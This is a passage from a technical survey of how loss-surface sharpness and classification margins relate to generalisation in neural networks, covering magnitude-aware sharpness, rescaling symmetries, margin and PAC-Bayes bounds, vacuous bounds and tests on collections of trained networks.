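The usual fix is magnitude-aware sharpness. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) call it adaptive sharpness in *ASAM* and prove that it stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-weight model with a radius of 0.1, each weight may now change by at most 10% of its own size, so at (10, 0.1) the first weight may change by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.01.

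To apply the same idea to the Hessian, multiply each entry by the absolute values of the two weights it refers to. At (10, 0.1), the Hessian has rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). The adjusted entries are 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The adjusted Hessian is therefore the same as at (1, 1), and so is its top eigenvalue.

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
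| Top eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Magnitude-aware top eigenvalue | 2 | 2 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Keskar's box also grows with the weights, but because of the added 1, it only partly corrects for rescaling them. For small ε, the worst-case rise in loss is about nine times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each weight's size to keep the computation stable, and they describe the constant as a trade-off between stability and adaptivity.

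They also offer a version that scales all the weights in an image filter by the filter's overall length. Scaling by the length of a whole layer isn't enough, because you can also rescale the weights into and out of a single hidden unit, and one number per layer cannot undo that.

Magnitude-aware sharpness can be computed as a worst case or an average, and the choice can reverse how two models rank. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. Under certain assumptions about the data, average magnitude-aware sharpness is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and worst-case magnitude-aware sharpness is proportional to the largest squared coefficient. For a model with one coefficient of 2 and the rest zero, the sum and the largest square are both 4. For a model with five coefficients of 1 and the rest zero, the sum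 is 5 and the largest square is 1, so this model is sharper than the first by the average measure and flatter by the worst-case measure.

### Symmetries that remain

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which rescalings occur in standard image networks and found that the main ones leave magnitude-aware sharpness unchanged in residual networks and at least approximately unchanged in vision transformers. Swapping two hidden units changes neither magnitude-aware nor plain sharpness, since it only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian.

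Transformers have another kind of symmetry. Their attention layers, which determine how much each part of the input influences the others, multiply pairs of weight matrices with no ReLU or similar function in between. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that multiplying one matrix of such a pair by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. This mixes the weights, so scaling each weight separately cannot undo it.

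For example, a linear network with two hidden units, incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 0) computes 1·1·x + 0·0·x = x. On the same training example as before, its magnitude-aware top eigenvalue is 2. Changing the incoming weights to (10, 9) and the outgoing weights to (1, −1) gives the same function, 10x − 9x = x, but raises the eigenvalue to 2 × (10² + 9²) = 362. So the objection of Dinh and colleagues applies again wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices directly.

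Constant terms, or biases, raise a similar problem. Adding 5 to the bias of every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but makes the biases larger, so magnitude-aware sharpness perturbs them more. Kwon and colleagues fix this by perturbing biases by a fixed amount whatever their size.

Depth also affects sharpness. A chain of L weights, all equal to 1, computes the same function as a single weight of 1, but its top eigenvalue is L, with or without the magnitude correction. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses such a chain to explain why the minimum possible sharpness of a deep linear network grows with its depth. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare sharpness only among networks of the same architecture, partly because changing the depth or width changes the loss surface.

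Dinh and colleagues point out more generally that any one-to-one change of parameters alters the geometry of the loss but not the predictions. For example, suppose we write the two weights as 1 + z₁ and 1 + z₂ and treat z₁ and z₂ as the parameters. The solution (1, 1) becomes z₁ = z₂ = 0. Magnitude-aware sharpness doesn't perturb parameters that are zero, so it comes out as 0 instead of 2. A residual connection gives a layer this form by adding the layer's input to its output.

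Recent work tries to remove these ambiguities by treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point in a quotient space. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on that space for rescalings and permutations of hidden units, and *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach for networks with one hidden layer. The construction is harder for transformers, and the theorem in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) covers them only under several assumptions about their symmetries and training dynamics.

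### Large logits make the loss flat

Sharpness also depends on the margin. With two classes, let m be the logit margin and p the network's probability for the correct class. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m is p(1 − p). Increasing the margin from 2 to 5 raises p from 0.881 to 0.993 and lowers the curvature from 0.105 to 0.0067. Scaling up a network's logits therefore flattens its loss without changing any prediction.

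Magnitude-aware sharpness still depends on the scale of the logits. The theorem of Kwon and colleagues doesn't apply here because scaling up the logits changes the loss, unlike the rescalings of hidden layers. In a classifier with a single weight w whose margin equals w, the magnitude-aware curvature is w²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is 0.42 at w = 2, 0.17 at w = 5 and 0.0045 at w = 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that after training accuracy reaches 100%, magnitude-aware sharpness can keep falling towards zero along with the loss.

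Sharpness therefore mostly reflects the training examples with small margins. One example at a margin of 2 contributes about as much curvature in the logit as sixteen at a margin of 5. The training objective also affects this curvature. Plain cross-entropy can easily reach a margin of 5, but with two classes and a target probability of 0.9, label smoothing holds p near 0.9, where the curvature is 0.09, more than thirteen times as high. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature in each output is always 1.

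One way to remove the effect of logit scale, which Andriushchenko and colleagues take from earlier work, is to divide each example's logits by their standard deviation before computing the loss. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.63 and become 3.06, 1.84 and 0.61, and logits of 10, 6 and 2 become the same three numbers. The division can also remove much of the other information in the logits. With only two classes, the normalised margin is always 2 or −2, so the loss does not change until a prediction flips.

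### Probing a larger neighbourhood

The Hessian describes the loss very close to the trained weights. To measure sharpness farther from them, Cheng and colleagues define finite-scale versions of the magnitude-aware trace and top eigenvalue. For the trace, they add noise to each weight in proportion to its size, average the rise in loss and divide by σ², where σ is the scale of the noise. As σ shrinks to zero, this approaches half the ordinary magnitude-aware trace. For the top eigenvalue, they take equal steps in opposite directions, add the two rises in loss and divide by σ², then search for the direction that maximizes the result. Stepping both ways cancels the slope, so the measure still reflects curvature when the network is not quite at a minimum.

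Their largest scale is σ = 0.5, at which the typical change in a weight is half its size. The single-weight classifier shows why the scale can matter. At w = 10, the curvature predicts that such noise will raise the loss by about 0.0006, but the actual average rise is about 0.06, because in about 2% of draws the noise makes the weight negative and flips the prediction. The Hessian at w = 10 does not reflect this because the loss is almost flat there. Cheng and colleagues found that the scale of the perturbation usually mattered much more for predicting the generalisation gap than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue.

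### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a measure based on how unevenly the curvature is spread across directions. They argue that the trace and the top eigenvalue each reflect only part of the Hessian's spectrum, which is the full list of its eigenvalues. For one layer of the network, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. They then compute the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

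(1/(1 − α)) · log Σ pᵢ^α

*Rényi sharpness* is the negative of the Rényi entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, after dividing each eigenvalue by their sum (the trace). The order α is a positive number other than 1, and a larger α gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. Four eigenvalues of 1 give shares of 0.25 each and a Rényi sharpness of −1.39 for every α. Eigenvalues of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same trace but a higher Rényi sharpness, −0.72 for α = 0.5 and −0.21 for α = 1.5.

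Multiplying all of a layer's eigenvalues by 100 does not change its Rényi sharpness, even though the loss then has 100 times the curvature in every direction. This differs considerably from the usual meaning of sharpness. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so it does not change the measure either. But rescaling a single hidden unit changes only some of the eigenvalues, so it can change the Rényi sharpness.

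The choice of α is a weak point. Zhang, Sun and Liu recommend 0.5 for layers whose non-negligible eigenvalues form widely separated clusters, and 1.5 for layers with only a few dominant eigenvalues. In 1,451 of 1,630 cases, this rule gave the α at which the measure correlated best with the generalisation gap. However, the correlations they plot use whichever α did best, so they tuned the measure on held-out data.

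### What the computations require

Expected sharpness is the simplest to compute. It requires one run of the network over the chosen training examples for each draw of noise, and no gradients.

Computing worst-case sharpness requires a search, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat solutions, takes a single step in the direction of the gradient. To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues ran only 10 iterations of a standard optimiser because evaluating the loss on the full training set was slow. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an algorithm that sets its own step size and found that 20 steps were typically enough. A search that stops too early underestimates the maximum rise in loss, so it can make a sharp network look flat.

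The full Hessian H is too large to write out for most networks. For the small Inception network from the random-label experiments, which has 1.65 million weights, it would have 2.7 trillion entries and take up about 11 terabytes at four bytes each. Multiplying H by a given vector doesn't require writing H out, and takes a small multiple of the compute of one gradient. Hutchinson's method uses these products to estimate the trace. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, computes v·Hv and averages over many draws. For the two-weight model at (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) gives 4 and (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 2, which is the trace. Lanczos iteration uses repeated products of the same kind to find the top eigenvalue.

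Computing Rényi sharpness requires the trace of the Hessian and the trace of the Hessian raised to the power α. Zhang, Sun and Liu estimate the second trace by combining random vectors with Lanczos iteration. This is practical for a trained network, but they calculate that penalising the exact quantity during training would take dozens of times as much compute, so their training method uses a gradient-based approximation.

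## What theory proves about margin, sharpness and test error

The theorems that connect margin and sharpness to test error, the share of new examples a classifier gets wrong, are upper bounds. Most of them have this form:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (complexity term)

We can choose any threshold γ. A higher γ raises the first term, because more training examples have margins below it, and lowers the second. Like the classical guarantees based on training accuracy, the inequality holds with high probability for every classifier in some large set at once, provided that new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

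### Linear separators

Take a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that predicts the sign of a weighted sum w·x. If the weight vector w has length 1, the margin of an example with label y is y(w·x), which is its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Suppose no input is longer than R. In 1999, Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved that if all n training examples have a margin of at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

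test error ≤ c · ( (R/γ)² · ln²(n)/n + ln(e/δ)/n )

where c is a constant that is the same for every problem. The number of input dimensions does not appear. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, contrast this with the classical guarantee for linear separators, which is roughly the number of dimensions p divided by n. The classical guarantee is enough when n is much larger than p. But it gets worse as p grows, so it cannot explain a classifier that does equally well in 1,000 and in 100,000 dimensions.

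A later proof shows how the margin replaces the dimension. Randomly projecting the inputs and weights into k dimensions changes each w·x slightly. If k is a large enough multiple of (R/γ)², up to a logarithmic factor, the change is below γ/2 for nearly all examples, so nearly all examples with margin γ stay on the correct side. In k dimensions, one can round the weights to a finite grid, which leaves a finite list of classifiers. A guarantee for that list carries back to the original classifier. A larger margin allows a smaller k and therefore a shorter list.

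Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the sharpest version. With R = 1 and L for the share of training examples with margin at most γ, it is

test error ≤ L + c · ( √( L · ( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n )

If all 50,000 training examples have a margin of at least 0.1, then L = 0 and the margin term is 7.2/500, or about 0.014. With a margin of 0.2, the term falls to about 0.004. Both numbers still need multiplying by c, which the theorem doesn't specify.

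An earlier lower bound matches this formula up to the constant. For nearly any choice of γ and L, there is a source of data and a separator with that margin profile whose test error is at least as large as the lower bound. So no guarantee based only on the margins and the number of examples can be substantially better. The lower bound is for the worst source of data, and the same separator may do much better on an easier one.

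### Voting classifiers

Boosting trains many simple classifiers in sequence, each concentrating on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. In 1998, Schapire and co-authors reported that with AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, test accuracy sometimes kept improving after the vote classified every training example correctly. This was surprising because each round makes the vote more complicated. They noticed that the margins kept growing too.

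The weights in the vote add up to 1, and the margin of an example is the total weight of the voters that are right minus the total weight of those that are wrong. If three voters have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the last is wrong, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It always lies between −1 and 1, so there is no scale to normalise away. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, give the 1998 theorem as

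test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c · √( ln(n) · ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n )

where |H| is the number of simple classifiers that boosting can choose from. The number of rounds is absent, so extra rounds do not weaken the guarantee as long as the margins hold up.

The proof approximates the full vote with an equal vote among N voters, drawn with probabilities equal to their weights. The sample's margin on an example differs from the full vote's by more than θ/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−θ²N/8), so a sample of about ln(n)/θ² voters approximates the full vote well. For n = 50,000 examples, that is about 43 voters at a margin of 0.5 and about 1,080 at a margin of 0.1. There are at most |H|^N such samples, and it is easier to prove a guarantee that covers all of them when there are fewer.

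In 1999 Breiman showed that the square root disappears when every training example has a margin of at least θ, which makes a small complexity term much smaller. Gao and Zhou combined the two results in 2013. Their bound was the best known until Larsen and Schalburg replaced a factor ln(n) under the square root with ln(e/L), where L is the share of examples below the threshold. With 50,000 examples and L = 0.1, this shrinks the affected term by a factor of about 1.8. They acknowledge that the gain is small, but the new bound matches a known lower bound, so margins alone cannot give a better guarantee when the set of simple classifiers is finite. For infinite sets, *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves a bound close to the lower bound and uses it to show that a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers is an optimal learner.

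*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) described the theory as almost complete for explanations that use only margins, and recommended looking for other quantities that might explain test error better. This was sensible advice, because in some boosting experiments, larger margins had already come with worse test error.

### Networks and spectral complexity

For a network, the theorem needs something to play the part of the weight vector's length. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the *spectral norm* of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how fast the outputs can change as the input moves. Their bound is

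test error ≤ (share of training examples with logit margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln(W) / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ) )

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set, W is the largest width of any layer, and Õ hides constants and some logarithms. R is the *spectral complexity*:

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

In this formula, sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. To compute bᵢ, we subtract a reference matrix from the layer's weight matrix, then add up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The reference matrix is fixed before training and is zero for a plain network and the identity for a residual one. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ is B√n and the main term is proportional to B·R/(γ√n). As before, this contains the data radius divided by the margin, B/γ, but it is now multiplied by the network's complexity, R.

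*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound would be false without the division by R. Scaling up the logits of a network that had memorised random labels would then push the bound almost to zero, while the network would still be wrong on 90% of new images.

The proof replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite list. This introduces an error in the layer's output, which the later layers multiply by at most the product of their spectral norms. An example with a larger margin can tolerate more error without being misclassified, so a larger margin allows a coarser list, as it does for linear separators.

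Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalisation on AlexNet, an early image network, trained without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw logit margins had similar distributions for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the random-label margins were clearly smaller. The product of the spectral norms also kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed the growth. But these are large contrasts, and the normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, looked about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although CIFAR-100 has real patterns to learn.

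### From noise tolerance to a bound

Sharpness enters through a different family of theorems, called PAC-Bayes. Before seeing any data, one fixes a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, one adds random noise u to the trained weights w, which gives a second distribution, centred on w. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error of the noisy network ≤ average training error of the noisy network + 2 · √( 2 · (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

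KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the prior. If both are normal with standard deviation σ for every weight, and the prior is centred on zero, KL is at most |w|²/(2σ²), where |w| is the length of the weight vector.

This is why the bound depends on both sharpness and weight norm. A flat network tolerates large noise without a rise in training error, so σ can be large and KL small. But the same σ gives a larger KL when the network's weights are far from the prior's centre. The table shows the complexity term for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

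| Length of weight vector | Noise per weight (σ) | KL | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 800 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.19 |

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) discusses this trade-off between norm and sharpness. The trade-off also weakens the rescaling objection. Rescaling can still make a network sharper and increase the norm of its weights, but the bound then becomes looser without becoming false, whereas a claim that sharp networks have high test error would be false.

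Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used this route to bound the error of the original network without noise. If the noise moves every logit by less than γ/4 with probability at least one half, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ plus

4 · √( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

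They then use the spectral norms again to bound how far noise can move the logits. The permitted σ is proportional to γ, so a network with twice the margin tolerates twice the noise and has a quarter of the KL. They also remove the rescaling problem by first balancing the layers to have equal spectral norms. The resulting bound contains the same product of spectral norms divided by the margin as the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is never worse than this one.

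### What "vacuous" means

The proof by Neyshabur and colleagues gives explicit constants, so it is possible to put numbers in. For a network with d layers of h units, KL is about

(42²/2) · d² · h · ln(4hd) · (B · s₁ · … · s_d / γ)² · Σ (Fᵢ/sᵢ)²

where B is the largest input length and Fᵢ, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of layer i's squared weights. Suppose a network has 5 layers of 1,024 units and 50,000 training examples. Set the term with the margin to 1, which the paper treats as the most optimistic case, and set every Fᵢ/sᵢ to 1, the smallest value possible. KL is then about 1.1 billion, and the complexity term is

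4 · √(1,120,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 599

The theorem thus guarantees a test error of at most 59,900%, which is uninformative because no classifier's error can exceed 100%. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound *vacuous* if it is no lower than the error from guessing labels at random, which is 90% for ten classes. This network would need about 18 billion training examples to bring the complexity term down to 1, and the bound would still be vacuous.

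Some PAC-Bayes bounds are not vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed one numerically instead of deriving it from norms, and it was lower for networks trained on true labels than for networks trained on random ones. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, point out that the small bounds hold for a network that has been compressed, had noise added, or been otherwise modified. Extending them to the original trained network is hard.

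### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound might still be useful if it fell when test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by varying the training set size, n. They trained networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units on MNIST with batch size 1, and stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a logit margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times the data, test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. Choosing a larger γ did not help. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the failure depends partly on the training settings.

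In their second result, Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to the method of proof, *uniform convergence*, which guarantees a small gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. They give a linear example where this method fails even when the set contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces, all of which do well on new data.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the class, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than n. One gradient step from zero weights learns the signal but also adds the noise of every training example to the weights. For a training example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin and the example's own stored noise contributes about 32. For a new example, the signal still contributes 4, but the example's noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes about 0 (with a standard deviation of about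 1 if D = 1,000n), so the classifier is almost always right.

Flipping the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a second dataset that is exactly as probable as the first, but each margin is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for all typical datasets and all the classifiers they produce. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the flipped set, where its error is 100% even though its test error is near 0, so any such bound is close to 1. A wide ReLU network trained to separate points on two nested spheres in 1,000 dimensions behaved in the same way.

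The example also gives reason for caution about training margins, because about eight ninths of each margin here comes from memorised noise. The result applies only to two-sided bounds on the difference between training and test error, which are the kind that existing techniques produce. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

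### What no bound can do

Gastpar and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension, no bound computed only from the trained classifier and the training data can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every source of data. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Any such bound fails to come within 1/8 of the true test error for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source.

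Margins, norms and sharpness do not determine test error on their own. The same trained classifier and training set can arise whether the true labels of unseen examples all agree with the classifier or are unrelated to it. The classifier fits the training labels in both cases, and its margins, norms and sharpness are identical, but its test error differs.

Even when a bound takes the training algorithm into account, it cannot be tight for every source of data if the algorithm learns certain classes of functions well. For functions that check whether a fixed group of input bits contains an odd number of ones, the estimate must sometimes be off by at least 1/4. Tight bounds are still possible under assumptions about both the algorithm and the data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend working on such bounds. They apply their first theorem to margin, norm and sharpness bounds but accept that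 other readings are reasonable.

This result does not rule out margin or sharpness as a practical predictor. The 49% covers all possible ways of labelling the data, and very few of those resemble the labels of real photographs. But a measure that works on photographs relies on some regularity in photographs and in how people train networks, so only experiments can show that it works.

### Why a valid bound need not rank models

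A valid bound on test error can rank networks in the wrong order. For example, network A could have a bound of 0.3 and a test error of 0.10, while network B has a bound of 0.5 and a test error of 0.05. Bounds of 600 and 700 are vacuous but may still rank two networks correctly. Proving a bound therefore doesn't establish that it is tight for the networks people train, or that it ranks them correctly. In their 2019 sweep, Jiang and colleagues found that measures taken from spectral bounds ranked networks poorly.

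Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show how a bound on test error can depend on something that does not affect that error. The machine finds the shortest weight vector w such that y(w·x) is at least 1 for every training example. The nearest training example is then 1/|w| from the boundary, so a short w means a large distance margin. Test error has an upper bound that grows with ρ|w|, where ρ is the length of the longest input vector.

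Doubling w after training changes no predictions, so the test error stays the same, but the quantity in the bound doubles. Halving w halves the quantity, but the guarantee no longer applies because the nearest examples now have y(w·x) = 0.5. The norm was informative about test error only because training the support vector machine had set it based on the data.

In neural networks, weight decay, the loss function and the length of training also change the norms. A norm-based bound may therefore track test error well among networks trained the same way but poorly among networks trained in different ways. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a measure needs testing over a stated range of training conditions, and that requiring measures to be truly causal could exclude some that work well in practice.

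### Low rank and average distance to the boundary

Recent theorems try to use more of the structure that training produces. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the fact that deep networks tend to end up with weight matrices of approximately low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. Its bounds measure this by raising each singular value (a matrix's stretching factors) to a power p and summing the results. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches the rank and the influence of the product of spectral norms disappears. The number of examples needed then scales with W·r·L², for width W, rank r and depth L. For a network of 5 layers, width 1,024 and rank 10, this gives 256,000, compared with about 26 million for a bound that counts the weights. Even before constants and logarithms are included, 256,000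 is five times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The bounds depend on the margin through the loss, which rises from 0 to 1 as an example's logit margin falls from γ to 0.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, go back to the distance margin. They define *class stability* S as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, over the whole population of inputs. It makes sense even for classifiers whose outputs jump, such as networks with heavily rounded weights. For a finite set of classifiers that all have stability of at least S, and under some conditions on the data, the complexity term is at most a constant times the largest of

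1/√n, (√c/S) · √( p/(nd) ), and 2 · exp( −dS²/(8c) )

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers (roughly the number of weights), d is the input dimension, and c describes how concentrated the inputs are. Doubling the average distance from the inputs to the boundary halves the middle term, so a large network can generalise if its boundary is far from typical inputs.

The same theorem implies that if the labels are noisy, a classifier that fits them all with about as many weights as examples must have low stability. Combining a near-perfect fit with high stability takes on the order of nd weights, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, the number is smaller. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width. Stability's use as a predictor is limited because the theorem concerns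 the average distance for the whole population, not for the training set, and because von Berg and colleagues leave open whether their bound avoids the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found.

### When the flattest solution generalises

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a good network arbitrarily sharp. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, ask whether rescaling can also make every bad network as flat as the flattest one. They study regression with a one-hidden-layer network and Gaussian inputs. The true output depends on only a few directions of the input, and the network has more hidden units than training examples, so it can fit every training label exactly. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

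They first remove the effect of rescaling by taking, for each network, the flattest version that computes the same function. For ReLU, if each hidden unit's incoming weights have length 1, the sharpness of that version is roughly

√d · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|)

where d is the input dimension and a₁ to a_m are the outgoing weights. What is left after rescaling is thus a kind of weight norm. Two of their theorems concern how small it can get. No exact fit can go below roughly √d. A network whose hidden units point almost at right angles to the true directions has a large test error, and its sharpness is at least about √n times that minimum. With 10,000 examples this is a factor of 100, up to constants and logarithms, and no rescaling can remove it. A network with the wrong features has to use large outgoing weights to fit the labels.

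Their main theorem covers all networks whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum. If the number of hidden units, m, is at least twice the number of training examples, n, the test loss of every such network approaches the best possible as n grows. The theorem also assumes that the true function is very close to one that a small network of the same kind can compute, and that the standard deviation of the label noise is below roughly 1/√(mn). For 500 examples and 1,000 hidden units, this limit is about 0.0014, so the labels must be almost noise-free.

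Others have constructed problems in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Vardhan and colleagues reply that these constructions rely on inputs with only two possible values per coordinate and do not carry over to Gaussian inputs. Real images fit neither description, so it is unclear which case is closer to practice. Vardhan and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. The flattest solution generalised in every case where the output depended on several directions in the input. When the output depended on a single direction, the flattest solution generalised for every activation function they tested except ReLU, the most common choice in practice.

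The theorem also does not show which networks of intermediate sharpness generalise better. Vardhan and colleagues note that, because of rescaling, a network with arbitrary sharpness may or may not generalise, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to end within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness.

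## Tests of margin measures on shared collections of trained networks

A valid bound can rank networks in the wrong order, so researchers test margins by training many networks and comparing each one's margins with its results on the test set. Because this takes a lot of computation, some groups publish their trained networks for others to reuse. Yiding Jiang of Google led the work on two such collections. One, from 2018, tested margin distributions, and the other was made for a 2020 competition open to any generalisation measure.

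### Predicting the gap from margin distributions

The 2018 collection by Jiang and colleagues contains 756 networks in three groups.

| Group | Networks | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 60–90.5% | 1–35 points |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 83–93.5% | 6–13.5 points |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 12–73% | 1–75 points |

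Within each group, the networks differ in width, weight decay, normalisation and data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images). Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also varies in the nine-layer group, and the learning rate varies in the residual groups.

For each network, the researchers took the 20 margin statistics described earlier, five at the input and five at each of three hidden layers. They fitted a linear regression from the logarithms of these statistics to the generalisation gap, using nine tenths of the networks in a group, and predicted the gaps of the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different tenth each time. The table gives the average R-squared on the networks left out.

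| Predictor | Nine-layer, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full measure | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| First hidden layer only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Third hidden layer only | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
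| Bound-based margins | 0.70 | – | – |

Leaving out the logarithms did more harm than leaving out the normalisation in all three groups.

Among single layers, the third hidden layer was the best predictor for the nine-layer networks and the worst for the CIFAR-100 networks. On the residual CIFAR-10 networks, no single layer scored above 0.33, but the four together scored 0.81. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a predictor needs margins from several layers. They also suspect that the residual CIFAR-10 group was harder to predict because its generalization gaps varied too little.

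The bound-based baseline takes the same five statistics from logit margins divided by spectral complexity, the quantity in the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. It uses only five numbers, while the researchers' own measure uses 20. To make the comparison fairer, they reduced their measure to its best four numbers, which still scored 0.88 on the nine-layer networks. But they chose those four for their performance, and on the residual CIFAR-10 networks the best four scored only 0.43. They also acknowledge that such bounds are meant as guarantees, not as estimates with a low average error.

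One set of coefficients also worked for several groups at once. A single regression fitted to both CIFAR-10 groups reached 0.88, one fitted to both residual groups reached 0.95, and one fitted to all 756 networks reached 0.93. Each regression was fitted to networks from every group it was tested on. The study did not test whether coefficients fitted on one dataset could predict gaps on another.

### Objections to the 2018 study

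In their 2019 paper, Jiang and colleagues, including all four researchers who wrote the 2018 study, listed three weaknesses in that study. Some measures had coefficients that had to be learned from the networks themselves. The networks could have vastly different training errors. The range of models was also narrow; their depth, for example, did not vary.

Testing on left-out networks only partly answers the objection that a regression with 20 coefficients could have fitted the quirks of 216 networks. An overfitted regression would have failed on the left-out networks, and this one did not. However, the researchers trained two or three networks with each configuration. If they split the networks at random, about nine in ten of the left-out nine-layer networks had the same configuration as a network in the fitting set. The test therefore shows that the regression works for networks much like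 those used to fit it.

Leaving networks out does not correct for differences in training error, because training error varies just as much among the left-out networks. The CIFAR-100 networks had test accuracies between 12% and 73%, so a network with a 1-point gap between training and test accuracy classified at most 74% of its training images correctly, and one with a 75-point gap classified at least 87% correctly. A statistic that measured only how well each network fit its training data could therefore have predicted much of the gap.

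The test also cannot make up for a lack of variety among the networks. The joint regression covers networks of 9 and 32 layers, but depth is constant within each group and changes only with the architecture, so the regression cannot separate their effects.

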